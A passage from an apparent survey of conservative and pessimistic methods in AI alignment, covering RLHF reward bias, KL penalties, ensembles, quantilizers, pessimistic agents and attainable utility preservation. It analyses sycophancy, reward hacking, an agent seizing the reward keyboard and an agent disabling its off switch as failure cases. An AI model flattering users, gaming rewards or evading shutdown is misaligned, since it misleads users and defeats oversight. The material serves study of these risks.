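The statistics behind lower confidence bounds support the second premise but not the third. Let the average proxy reward of option $a$ be $r(a) = v(a) + B(a)$, where $v$ is its value to people and $B$ is the bias of the proxy. If $\Gamma$ covers only estimation error, the chosen option $\hat a$ still has an average proxy reward of at least $r(b) - 2\Gamma(b)$ for any other option $b$. In terms of value to people, this becomes

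$$v(\hat a) \;\ge\; v(b) - 2\Gamma(b) - \big(B(\hat a) - B(b)\big)$$

More data shrinks $\Gamma$ but does not change $B$. A bias that is equal for all options cancels when the options are compared, so the harm comes from options that the proxy overrates more than others. Designers could widen $\Gamma$ to cover the bias, but only if they knew how large the bias could be.

### Answers that raters consistently overrate

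Language model developers rely on proxies because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then trains to earn high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

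$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree politely or correct it. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 70 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. The estimated reward for agreeing is then higher than the reward for correcting by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting two standard errors gives a lower bound of 0.80. But if the same raters checked the facts first, 70 per cent would choose the correction, so the difference they would endorse is −0.85. Collecting a million comparisons would only raise the lower bound to 0.84.

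This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of it strengthen after RLHF, and tries to trace the increase from biased comparisons through the reward model to the trained policy. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the bias in their comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias all raters in the same direction.

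A reward model can also learn the wrong pattern from reasonable comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A model can have this kind of flaw even if it fits the existing comparisons well. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that the model must also be reliable for the kinds of answer that optimization will lead to.

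### What a KL penalty can prevent

The standard safeguard in RLHF is a KL penalty towards a reference model, usually the language model before RLHF. The policy maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, much as ANCHOR does with its pretrained policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the kinds of answer the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small. They cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found in experiments that true performance starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too much.

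The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model agrees with mistaken users 40 per cent of the time and the reward difference is 0.85, the trained policy behaves as follows.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 40% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

A heavier penalty slows the drift towards flattery but never reverses it. For weak optimization, the share of agreeing responses changes by roughly the covariance between agreeing and reward under the reference model, divided by $\beta$. The covariance here is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.2, which accounts for the 2-percentage-point increase at $\beta = 10$. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a covariance of this kind also determines the direction of drift in the sycophancy analysis.

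The penalty is much better at preventing rare exploits. A policy that always gives an answer of reference probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. That is 0.9 for the agreeing answer and 13.8 for a strange answer that the reference model gives once in a million times. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an intermediate example where the answer with the highest reward and the lowest acceptability has a reference probability of 2 per cent, so its divergence would be 3.9. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the reference model in this example, so the reward would look sound in a check of typical answers.

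### Pessimistic reward models

Researchers have also made the reward itself pessimistic, typically by training an ensemble of reward models. The agent can use their mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For $K$ models with scores $r_i$, it is

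$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. A large $\beta$ penalizes shifts heavily and gives the mean, while a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

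Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a reward far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of the finer features of a distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

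Hahami and colleagues recommend replacing each answer's single score with a distribution of possible rewards, taken from an ensemble or a reward model with a Bayesian final layer. The spread must track real uncertainty, but ordinary training on comparisons makes this harder because it records a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. They also use a single $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which they acknowledge is a simplification, so the theory does not really determine how pessimistic to be.

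None of these rules corrects an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an answer by $h$, the exact formula returns a reward that is $h$ too high for any $\beta$. The mean and the minimum also rise by $h$, and the variance does not change.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit. If the true quality of each answer rises by some amount and the judges' shared error falls by the same amount, every score stays the same. For example, if ten judges score an answer 8, it may deserve an 8, or all ten may be overrating an answer that deserves a 5. No calculation from the scores, including how much the judges disagree, can distinguish these cases.

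Adding judges helps only with the errors that they do not share. If each of $J$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only 2.

Afrin and Shihab also consider a system that generates $K$ answers and selects the one with the highest mean score. They calculate that if the errors are normally distributed and the mean error has variance $V$, the selected answer's score exceeds its quality by at most $\sqrt{2V\ln K}$ on average, apart from any error that is the same for all answers to the prompt. The selected answer is worse than the best of the $K$ answers by at most twice that amount on average. With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 1,000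 answers, the limit on the excess score is 2.88 for five judges and 2.63 for an unlimited number.

Designers therefore need a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. A single outside measure has its own errors, which are indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this confusion by using two outside measures with independent errors. Ideally, the two measures use different mechanisms, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge. Two panels of raters who both favor flattering answers would not have independent errors.

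The same gap limits the guarantees of other pessimistic methods. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow for raters of different reliability. When one answer is truly better by 1 point, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks it 88 per cent of the time, and one with a reliability of −1 picks it 27 per cent. They calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward and select the answer with the highest lower bound. They prove that if the reward is linear in known features, the expected shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. But all the raters in this model share one reward function, so a liking for flattery common to them all would count as part of the true reward.

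*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds pessimism into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, after an adjustment for each prompt. If three models give an answer probabilities of 50, 40 and 5 per cent, PEPO counts it as 5 per cent before rescaling.

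For a finite set of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that data covering one good policy are enough, as in pessimistic value iteration. They report consistent improvements over DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their proof assumes that the labels follow the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model. If the raters overrate agreement, every part of the data will contain the same bias, and the models will all be wrong in the same way.

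Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers instead. They train the reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers lay far from the reference model's answers in the reward model's internal representation. Miao and colleagues penalise that distance, prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism, and argue that it restricts the policy less than a KL penalty on each token. The penalty should help against odd exploits, such as extreme repetition. But if the reference model already agrees with the user 40 per cent of the time, an agreeing answer would probably not be an outlier, so the penalty would miss it.

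### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even when reward errors are rare, if some of them are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, those policies are on average hardly better for people than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

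In the proof, the policy assigns a total probability of $c/t$ to answers with rewards above some level $t$, which adds about $c$ to the average reward. The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-x}$.

| Level $t$ | Probability of an extreme answer | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
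|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.01 | 977 |

For the same average reward, the policy's KL divergence stays near 10 when the tail is light but shrinks towards zero when it is heavy.

The Rényi divergence in the last column, here of order 2, is $\ln\sum_i p_i^2/q_i$ for distributions $p$ and $q$. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more than the KL divergence does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence and proves that a fixed limit on it rules out unlimited reward inflation. The proof covers a class of tails that includes the heavy one in the table. The change makes no difference for answers that are already common. Always agreeing with users who hold a mistaken belief has a Rényi divergence of 0.9,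 the same as its KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and a bounded reward function prevents the problem altogether. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value of answers to any level if that value has no upper limit and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. With independent errors, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true value and another for the error, so the true value rises as if there were no error.

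They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

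Independence is the less plausible condition. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw performance decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. They give a counterexample in which errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. The answers with the highest proxy scores are mediocre ones with lucky errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to where it started. Flattery also violates independence, because the raters' error depends on whether the answer corrects the user.

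### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In some experiments, pessimistic agents behaved well even when the reward was useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the resulting policies moved well and stayed upright. Some outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

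Their explanation combines two causes. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids any action that may lead outside the data, even many steps later, a tendency they call a survival instinct. The second is a bias in the data. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly of good behaviour, and an agent that tries to stay within the data learns not to fall.

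A small grid with a key and some lava illustrates this. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration gave short recordings the lowest value, so it learned to reach the key under all three wrong rewards, whereas plain imitation of the data failed.

Li and colleagues prove that an agent trained on any reward in a given class will learn a policy close to optimal by the true reward, if the agent is pessimistic enough and every policy that stays within the data does well by the true reward. They also prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, the agent will stay in safe states with high probability whatever reward it is trained on. In a preliminary test, they deleted all recorded steps with a safety cost and trained ordinary offline methods on the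 rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialised ones, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

The effect depends heavily on the data and the algorithm. In the halfcheetah datasets, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Results were also weaker on datasets that mixed many policies, because a learned policy could stay within the data in more ways. A more diverse dataset, which would normally help an offline agent, can make it more sensitive to a wrong reward. Conservative Q-learning was less robust than two methods with stronger theoretical guarantees of pessimism, and with wrong rewards it failed almost completely on the two-legged walker.

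In these cases, the data provide information about what people want that the reward lacks. Li and colleagues warn that the data can also mislead. If users tend to leave after being corrected, recorded conversations with an agreeable assistant will be longer. An agent that favours long recordings would then learn to flatter users, even if the reward were right.

### "Pessimism's Paradox"

Conservative training can even make reward hacking worse, according to *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, set by $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. They then trained each version online on mathematics problems, with rewards from an ensemble of three smaller models, and tracked how often its answers were correct.

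To measure hacking, they divide the proxy reward and the true accuracy each by its size at the start of online training, then subtract the second result from the first. They add up this difference over the run, counting only the periods when it is positive.

| $\beta$ in offline training | Cumulative hacking score | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
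| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues report that the scores rise with $\beta$ at $p < 0.05$, but three settings of $\beta$ are too few to support that claim. Three scores can be ordered in six ways, two of which consistently rise or fall with $\beta$, so the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value for a rank correlation is 1/3. Sahoo and colleagues also report no repeated runs, although they recommend at least three.

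The comparison also varies the online penalty along with offline conservatism. During online training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is proportional to the same $\beta$, divided by a measure of how far the model has already moved. For the same movement, the most conservative version therefore had a penalty 7.7 times as strong as the least conservative one, so we cannot separate the effect of offline conservatism from that of the online penalty.

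The measurements do not fit the proposed mechanism, in which a high $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data, into areas where the reward models' errors are easy to exploit. The three models had almost identical entropy, a measure of how varied their choices are, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative model became slightly more varied during online training, and its answers were closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two. The theory is inconsistent, because entropy falls as $\beta$ rises according to the main text but rises according to the proof in the appendix.

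The score is sensitive to starting values. The gap was negative for most of the run, which means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to where each started. For the lowest $\beta$, it fell to about −3 million, possibly because the formula divided by a starting value close to zero. If the first accuracy measurement were zero, for example, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001, and an accuracy of 36 per cent would become 3.6 million. The cumulative score would then count those periods as free of hacking, which would make the least conservative model look better than it was.

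The paradox is therefore a hypothesis. A fairer test would hold the online penalty fixed and repeat each run with several random seeds. With five values of $\beta$ instead of three, a perfect ordering would have a $p$-value of about 0.017.

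## Agents designed to avoid unprecedented outcomes

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, often call an agent "conservative" if it avoids causing things that have never happened before, even when its reward function favours them. If this works, designers can prevent disasters that they never thought to penalise. Proposals for such agents range from theorems about idealised agents to informal sketches.

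### Assuming the worst about the unfamiliar

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines the most formal of these agents. The agent acts in a single run without restarts, and its environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. It starts with a countable set of world-models that each predict the next observation and reward from the whole history, and it updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule.

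At every step, the agent takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the probability. It then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the worst of these models:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of selected models, and values are scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose the warehouse robot comes across a hatch nobody has ever used.

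| World-model | Probability | Value of using the hatch | Value of using the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hatch is a fast route | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The hatch is a fairly fast route | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The hatch leads to disaster | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises expected reward uses the hatch, which averages 0.87 against 0.60 for the aisle. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also uses the hatch. With $\beta = 0.99$, it has to include the third, so it stays in the aisle.

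Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

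Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In their example, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### What the theorem on precedent guarantees

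The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened. Among the agent's world-models is a gloomy one that matches the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. If $w_E$ is the prior probability of this gloomy model, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier observation can favor the true model over the gloomy one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays in the set that the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

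The remaining risk is that misleading observations make both the true model and the pessimistic one look improbable. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, which gives the bound.

If the mentor would never cause $E$ either, $E$ will probably never happen. The designers do not have to define $E$ or recognise it when it occurs. $E$ can include delayed harm, such as an action that makes a fatal collision likely next week. However, a program must be able to detect $E$ within the computing limits set for the world-models, and the true environment must be one of those models.

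The pessimism parameter also has to be extremely close to 1. With $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is 50 per cent if $w_E$ is 2 per cent, and it guarantees nothing if $w_E$ is 1 per cent or less. If a model's prior probability halves with every extra bit in its program, and detecting $E$ takes 20 extra bits, the gloomy model has about a millionth of the true model's probability.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose a long series of actions first, so that the true model becomes much more probable. This helps but does not change the ratio between the two models. Even if the true model reaches a probability of one half, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires $\beta$ to be within about 5 billionths of 1.

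At that level, the agent must also consider models that predict bad outcomes from similarly simple but harmless events, such as the first delivery to a new shelf, so it may have to ask the mentor about almost everything for a very long time. The theorem that deferral eventually dies out gives no time limit, and Cohen and Hutter point out that no bound on lost reward is possible in environments this general, because an agent may fall into an inescapable trap. Nobody knows whether an agent pessimistic enough to trust would also be useful.

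Precedent is also an imperfect guide to safety. If the mentor once speeds past a blind corner, the theorem no longer protects against speeding there. The theorem also applies to beneficial events that have never happened, such as the first cure for a disease, just as it does to unprecedented catastrophes. Inaction can count as an unprecedented event too. If a shelf is about to fall on someone, the robot may ask its mentor whether to keep still, but the mentor may not answer in time.

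The agent's design could still help when rewards are wrong. Suppose operators enter the agent's reward on a keyboard, and the agent has two models, one in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and one in which it depends only on which keys are pressed. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from doing so, because in the first model the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter make this argument only informally, and they acknowledge that their agent is intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

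### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a related agent that has no reward function and only imitates a demonstrator. The agent has a set of models of the demonstrator and considers only the most probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

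| | Aisle | Side aisle | Shortcut | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the demonstrator | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model of the demonstrator | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The robot never takes the shortcut on its own, because one plausible model assigns it zero probability. PEPO, the pessimistic version of direct preference optimization, also takes the lowest probability across models, but it rescales these minimums instead of asking for help.

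In a simulated travel agency, the imitator had to learn the restaurant preferences of three clients who would leave if its recommendations were clearly wrong. It considered about 530,000 models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. But the bound is extremely loose. With the travel agency's settings, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$, which in practice means events the demonstrator would never cause. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, a requirement that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings.

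*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), a doctoral thesis, presents both agents and also addresses the computation needed to measure uncertainty. It introduces a faster version of Gaussian process modelling, a standard way to make predictions with error bars. In the basic method, ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long to process, while in the new version the running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. This makes measuring uncertainty faster, but it does not make the idealised agents practical.

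### Why an ordinary imitator is a weak anchor

Language model developers use a KL penalty to keep a model close to one trained to imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty could fail for a much more capable agent, even if the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy.

A Bayesian imitator cannot rule out that people will behave differently in a new situation, so it must give some probability to the hypothesis that, after some event it has never seen, they will start to maximise the agent's reward by any means. If this hypothesis adds 30 bits to a program, the imitator gives it a probability of at least $2^{-30}$. An agent can then switch to that behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, the unit used elsewhere. This bound holds for the rest of the agent's life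 because, once the switch has happened, the imitator predicts that the behaviour will continue.

More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A limit on total variation distance would be even worse. If the limit is 0.01, the agent can put 1 per cent of its probability on a catastrophic plan that the trusted person would never follow. With a KL constraint to that person's *actual* policy, putting any probability on that plan would make the divergence infinite, so the KL constraint's weakness comes from using an imitation in place of the person.

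Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to give empty replies, and the student then did the same. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. Longer conversations with the same budget had at least as high a share of empty replies, although the divergence per token was lower. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the trained one 89 per cent of the time.

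A divergence of 10 is enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence that often. If they are right, Mixtral assigned the behaviour too high a probability. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. It also used only one task, and the researchers discarded one of the four runs with a budget of 10 because that agent had not learned to earn enough reward.

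They propose anchoring the agent to the pessimistic imitator instead. If the true demonstrator is among the models that the imitator takes seriously, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$$

and any policy $\pi$ within the limit for the imitator is also within it for the demonstrator. In the example with three routes, the robot could never take the shortcut without an infinite divergence. Sometimes no policy meets the limit, and the agent has to ask for help.

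No one has tested this in practice, because there is no tractable version of the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble of models is an obvious substitute, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all make the same error.

Bengio, Cohen and others take a related approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), where a separate system checks actions before the agent takes them. The system looks for plausible hypotheses about the world under which an action is likely to cause harm, and uses them to bound the probability of that harm. This check could be added to an existing agent, but it requires designers to specify what counts as harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent does not.

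### Choosing at random among the better options

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a simpler way to limit optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If the system maximises a utility function (a score for outcomes) that leaves out market crashes, it has no incentive to avoid causing one.

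A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions or plans, such as those that people typically choose. It ranks them by utility and picks at random from the top share $q$, weighted by their probabilities in the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$, it discards all but the best tenth of plans, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If $P$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $P_0$ is the base distribution, then for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

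$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac1q\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_0}[c(a)]$$

For example, if typical plans cause a serious accident one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most one time in 1,000. The designers do not have to know the cost function. Among all methods of choosing plans that satisfy this limit for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

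However, useful plans may be rare. If only one human plan in a billion is brilliant, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to choose such a plan reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the usual harm. Critics have compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimizer that can only use plans with a short description, of about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Here, that is about 30 bits, which may be enough to describe a dangerous plan.

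The bound also weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one step at a time. If it picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can be up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers can avoid this by ranking complete plans, but complete plans are much harder to generate and evaluate.

Choosing from human behaviour also does not prevent harm that is already common. If the base distribution is the language model that agrees with mistaken users 40 per cent of the time, and the reward favours agreement, a quantilizer with $q = 0.4$ or less always agrees and so never corrects them. The bound still holds, because the harm from flattery rises by a factor of at most 2.5.

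*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) offers a partial reply. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If so, the reward function is most accurate for common actions. This is plausible for late braking, since drivers who often do it have seen the results, but less so for flattery, which people may not recognise as a mistake.

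If the base distribution is a learned imitation of people, its errors also carry over to the quantilizer. If the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 to a behaviour that people never show, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could choose that behaviour with a probability of up to 1 in 220. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

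### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not need a distribution of human behaviour. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Besides its main reward $R$, the agent has several auxiliary rewards, and it learns how well it could do on each of them. It then maximises

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

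where $Q_i$ is the attainable value under auxiliary reward $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An action incurs a penalty if it changes what the agent could achieve later.

Suppose the warehouse robot can earn an extra point by shoving a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The robot has ten auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and the shove makes three of them impossible. The penalty is $0.3\lambda$, so the robot leaves the crate alone if $\lambda$ is above about 3.3.

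The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. If the robot disabled its off switch, it would have more time to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty only on losses would give it no reason to leave the switch alone.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds and found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made the agent behave conservatively while still completing its tasks. For example, it avoided pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. This is encouraging because the designers had not listed that or any other side effect to avoid. However, a handful of random goals can cover most of what matters in a grid world, and they are much less likely to do so in a city.

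AUP does not bound harm, because a large enough reward can outweigh its penalty for certain changes. Someone also has to choose $\lambda$, which is no easier than choosing the penalty weight in conservative Q-learning.

An action can also be harmful without changing what the agent can do. If the robot reads customers' private letters and puts them back, it can still reach all its auxiliary goals, so the penalty is close to zero. Comparing every action with doing nothing also causes a problem when doing nothing is dangerous. A robot halfway down a ramp with a heavy load may have to brake to avoid hitting someone. If braking changes its future options more than rolling on does, AUP penalises it for preventing the accident.

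### Narrow concepts and ordinary plans

The least formal proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of conservative concepts. Machine learning systems tend to learn a simple rule that separates positive examples from negative ones, and such a rule may include many things unlike any of the examples. A conservative concept should also be simple, but it should include as little as possible.

| Rule | Numbers up to a million that it admits |
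|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 500,000 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is simple but very broad. The last is as narrow as possible, but it is just a list, so it cannot identify new examples. A conservative learner would choose one of the two rules in between.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that must make a burrito safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects was a poisoned burrito, nothing in the examples would lead a simple rule to exclude poison. Adding an example with botulinum toxin might not help with ricin, and the designers would have to think of every poison in advance. A narrow concept might exclude all poisons, because none of the five burritos contained any. The concept has to describe the burrito itself, since a poisoned one can look the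 same in a photograph.

Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, the system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, rather than build microscopic machines to assemble it. If an unusual step seemed much better in other ways, the system could ask the user about it.

This approach has no theorems or bounds. Nobody has defined how narrow a concept should be, or which resemblances matter when a system compares a plan with earlier ones. Ordinary methods can also do serious harm. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system whose goal is to make people smile might give them heroin instead of inventing a new drug, because heroin already exists.

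Critics have objected that a system of modest ability that learns from ordinary burritos will probably make ordinary burritos without any special work. They add that the problem remains unsolved for a far more capable system, which would search everything its concept of a burrito allows for the option that scores highest, and even a narrow concept may allow something dangerous. Yudkowsky recognises this danger and presents conservatism as one safeguard among several. It could, for example, stop a system from exploiting a loophole in a penalty on side effects if doing so required a very unusual plan.

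## Conservatism as a design attitude, and how to tell it from the technique

Researchers use "conservative" to describe both Cohen and Hutter's agent, which comes with a bound on the probability of unprecedented events, and Yudkowsky's conservative concepts, which come without any theorem. The AI Alignment Forum's page of posts on *Conservatism (AI)* lists Cohen and Hutter's work alongside a post on "philosophical conservatism" and doesn't define the term. Readers have to work out whether a writer is claiming a bound or expressing a preference for caution.

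### Caution without a number

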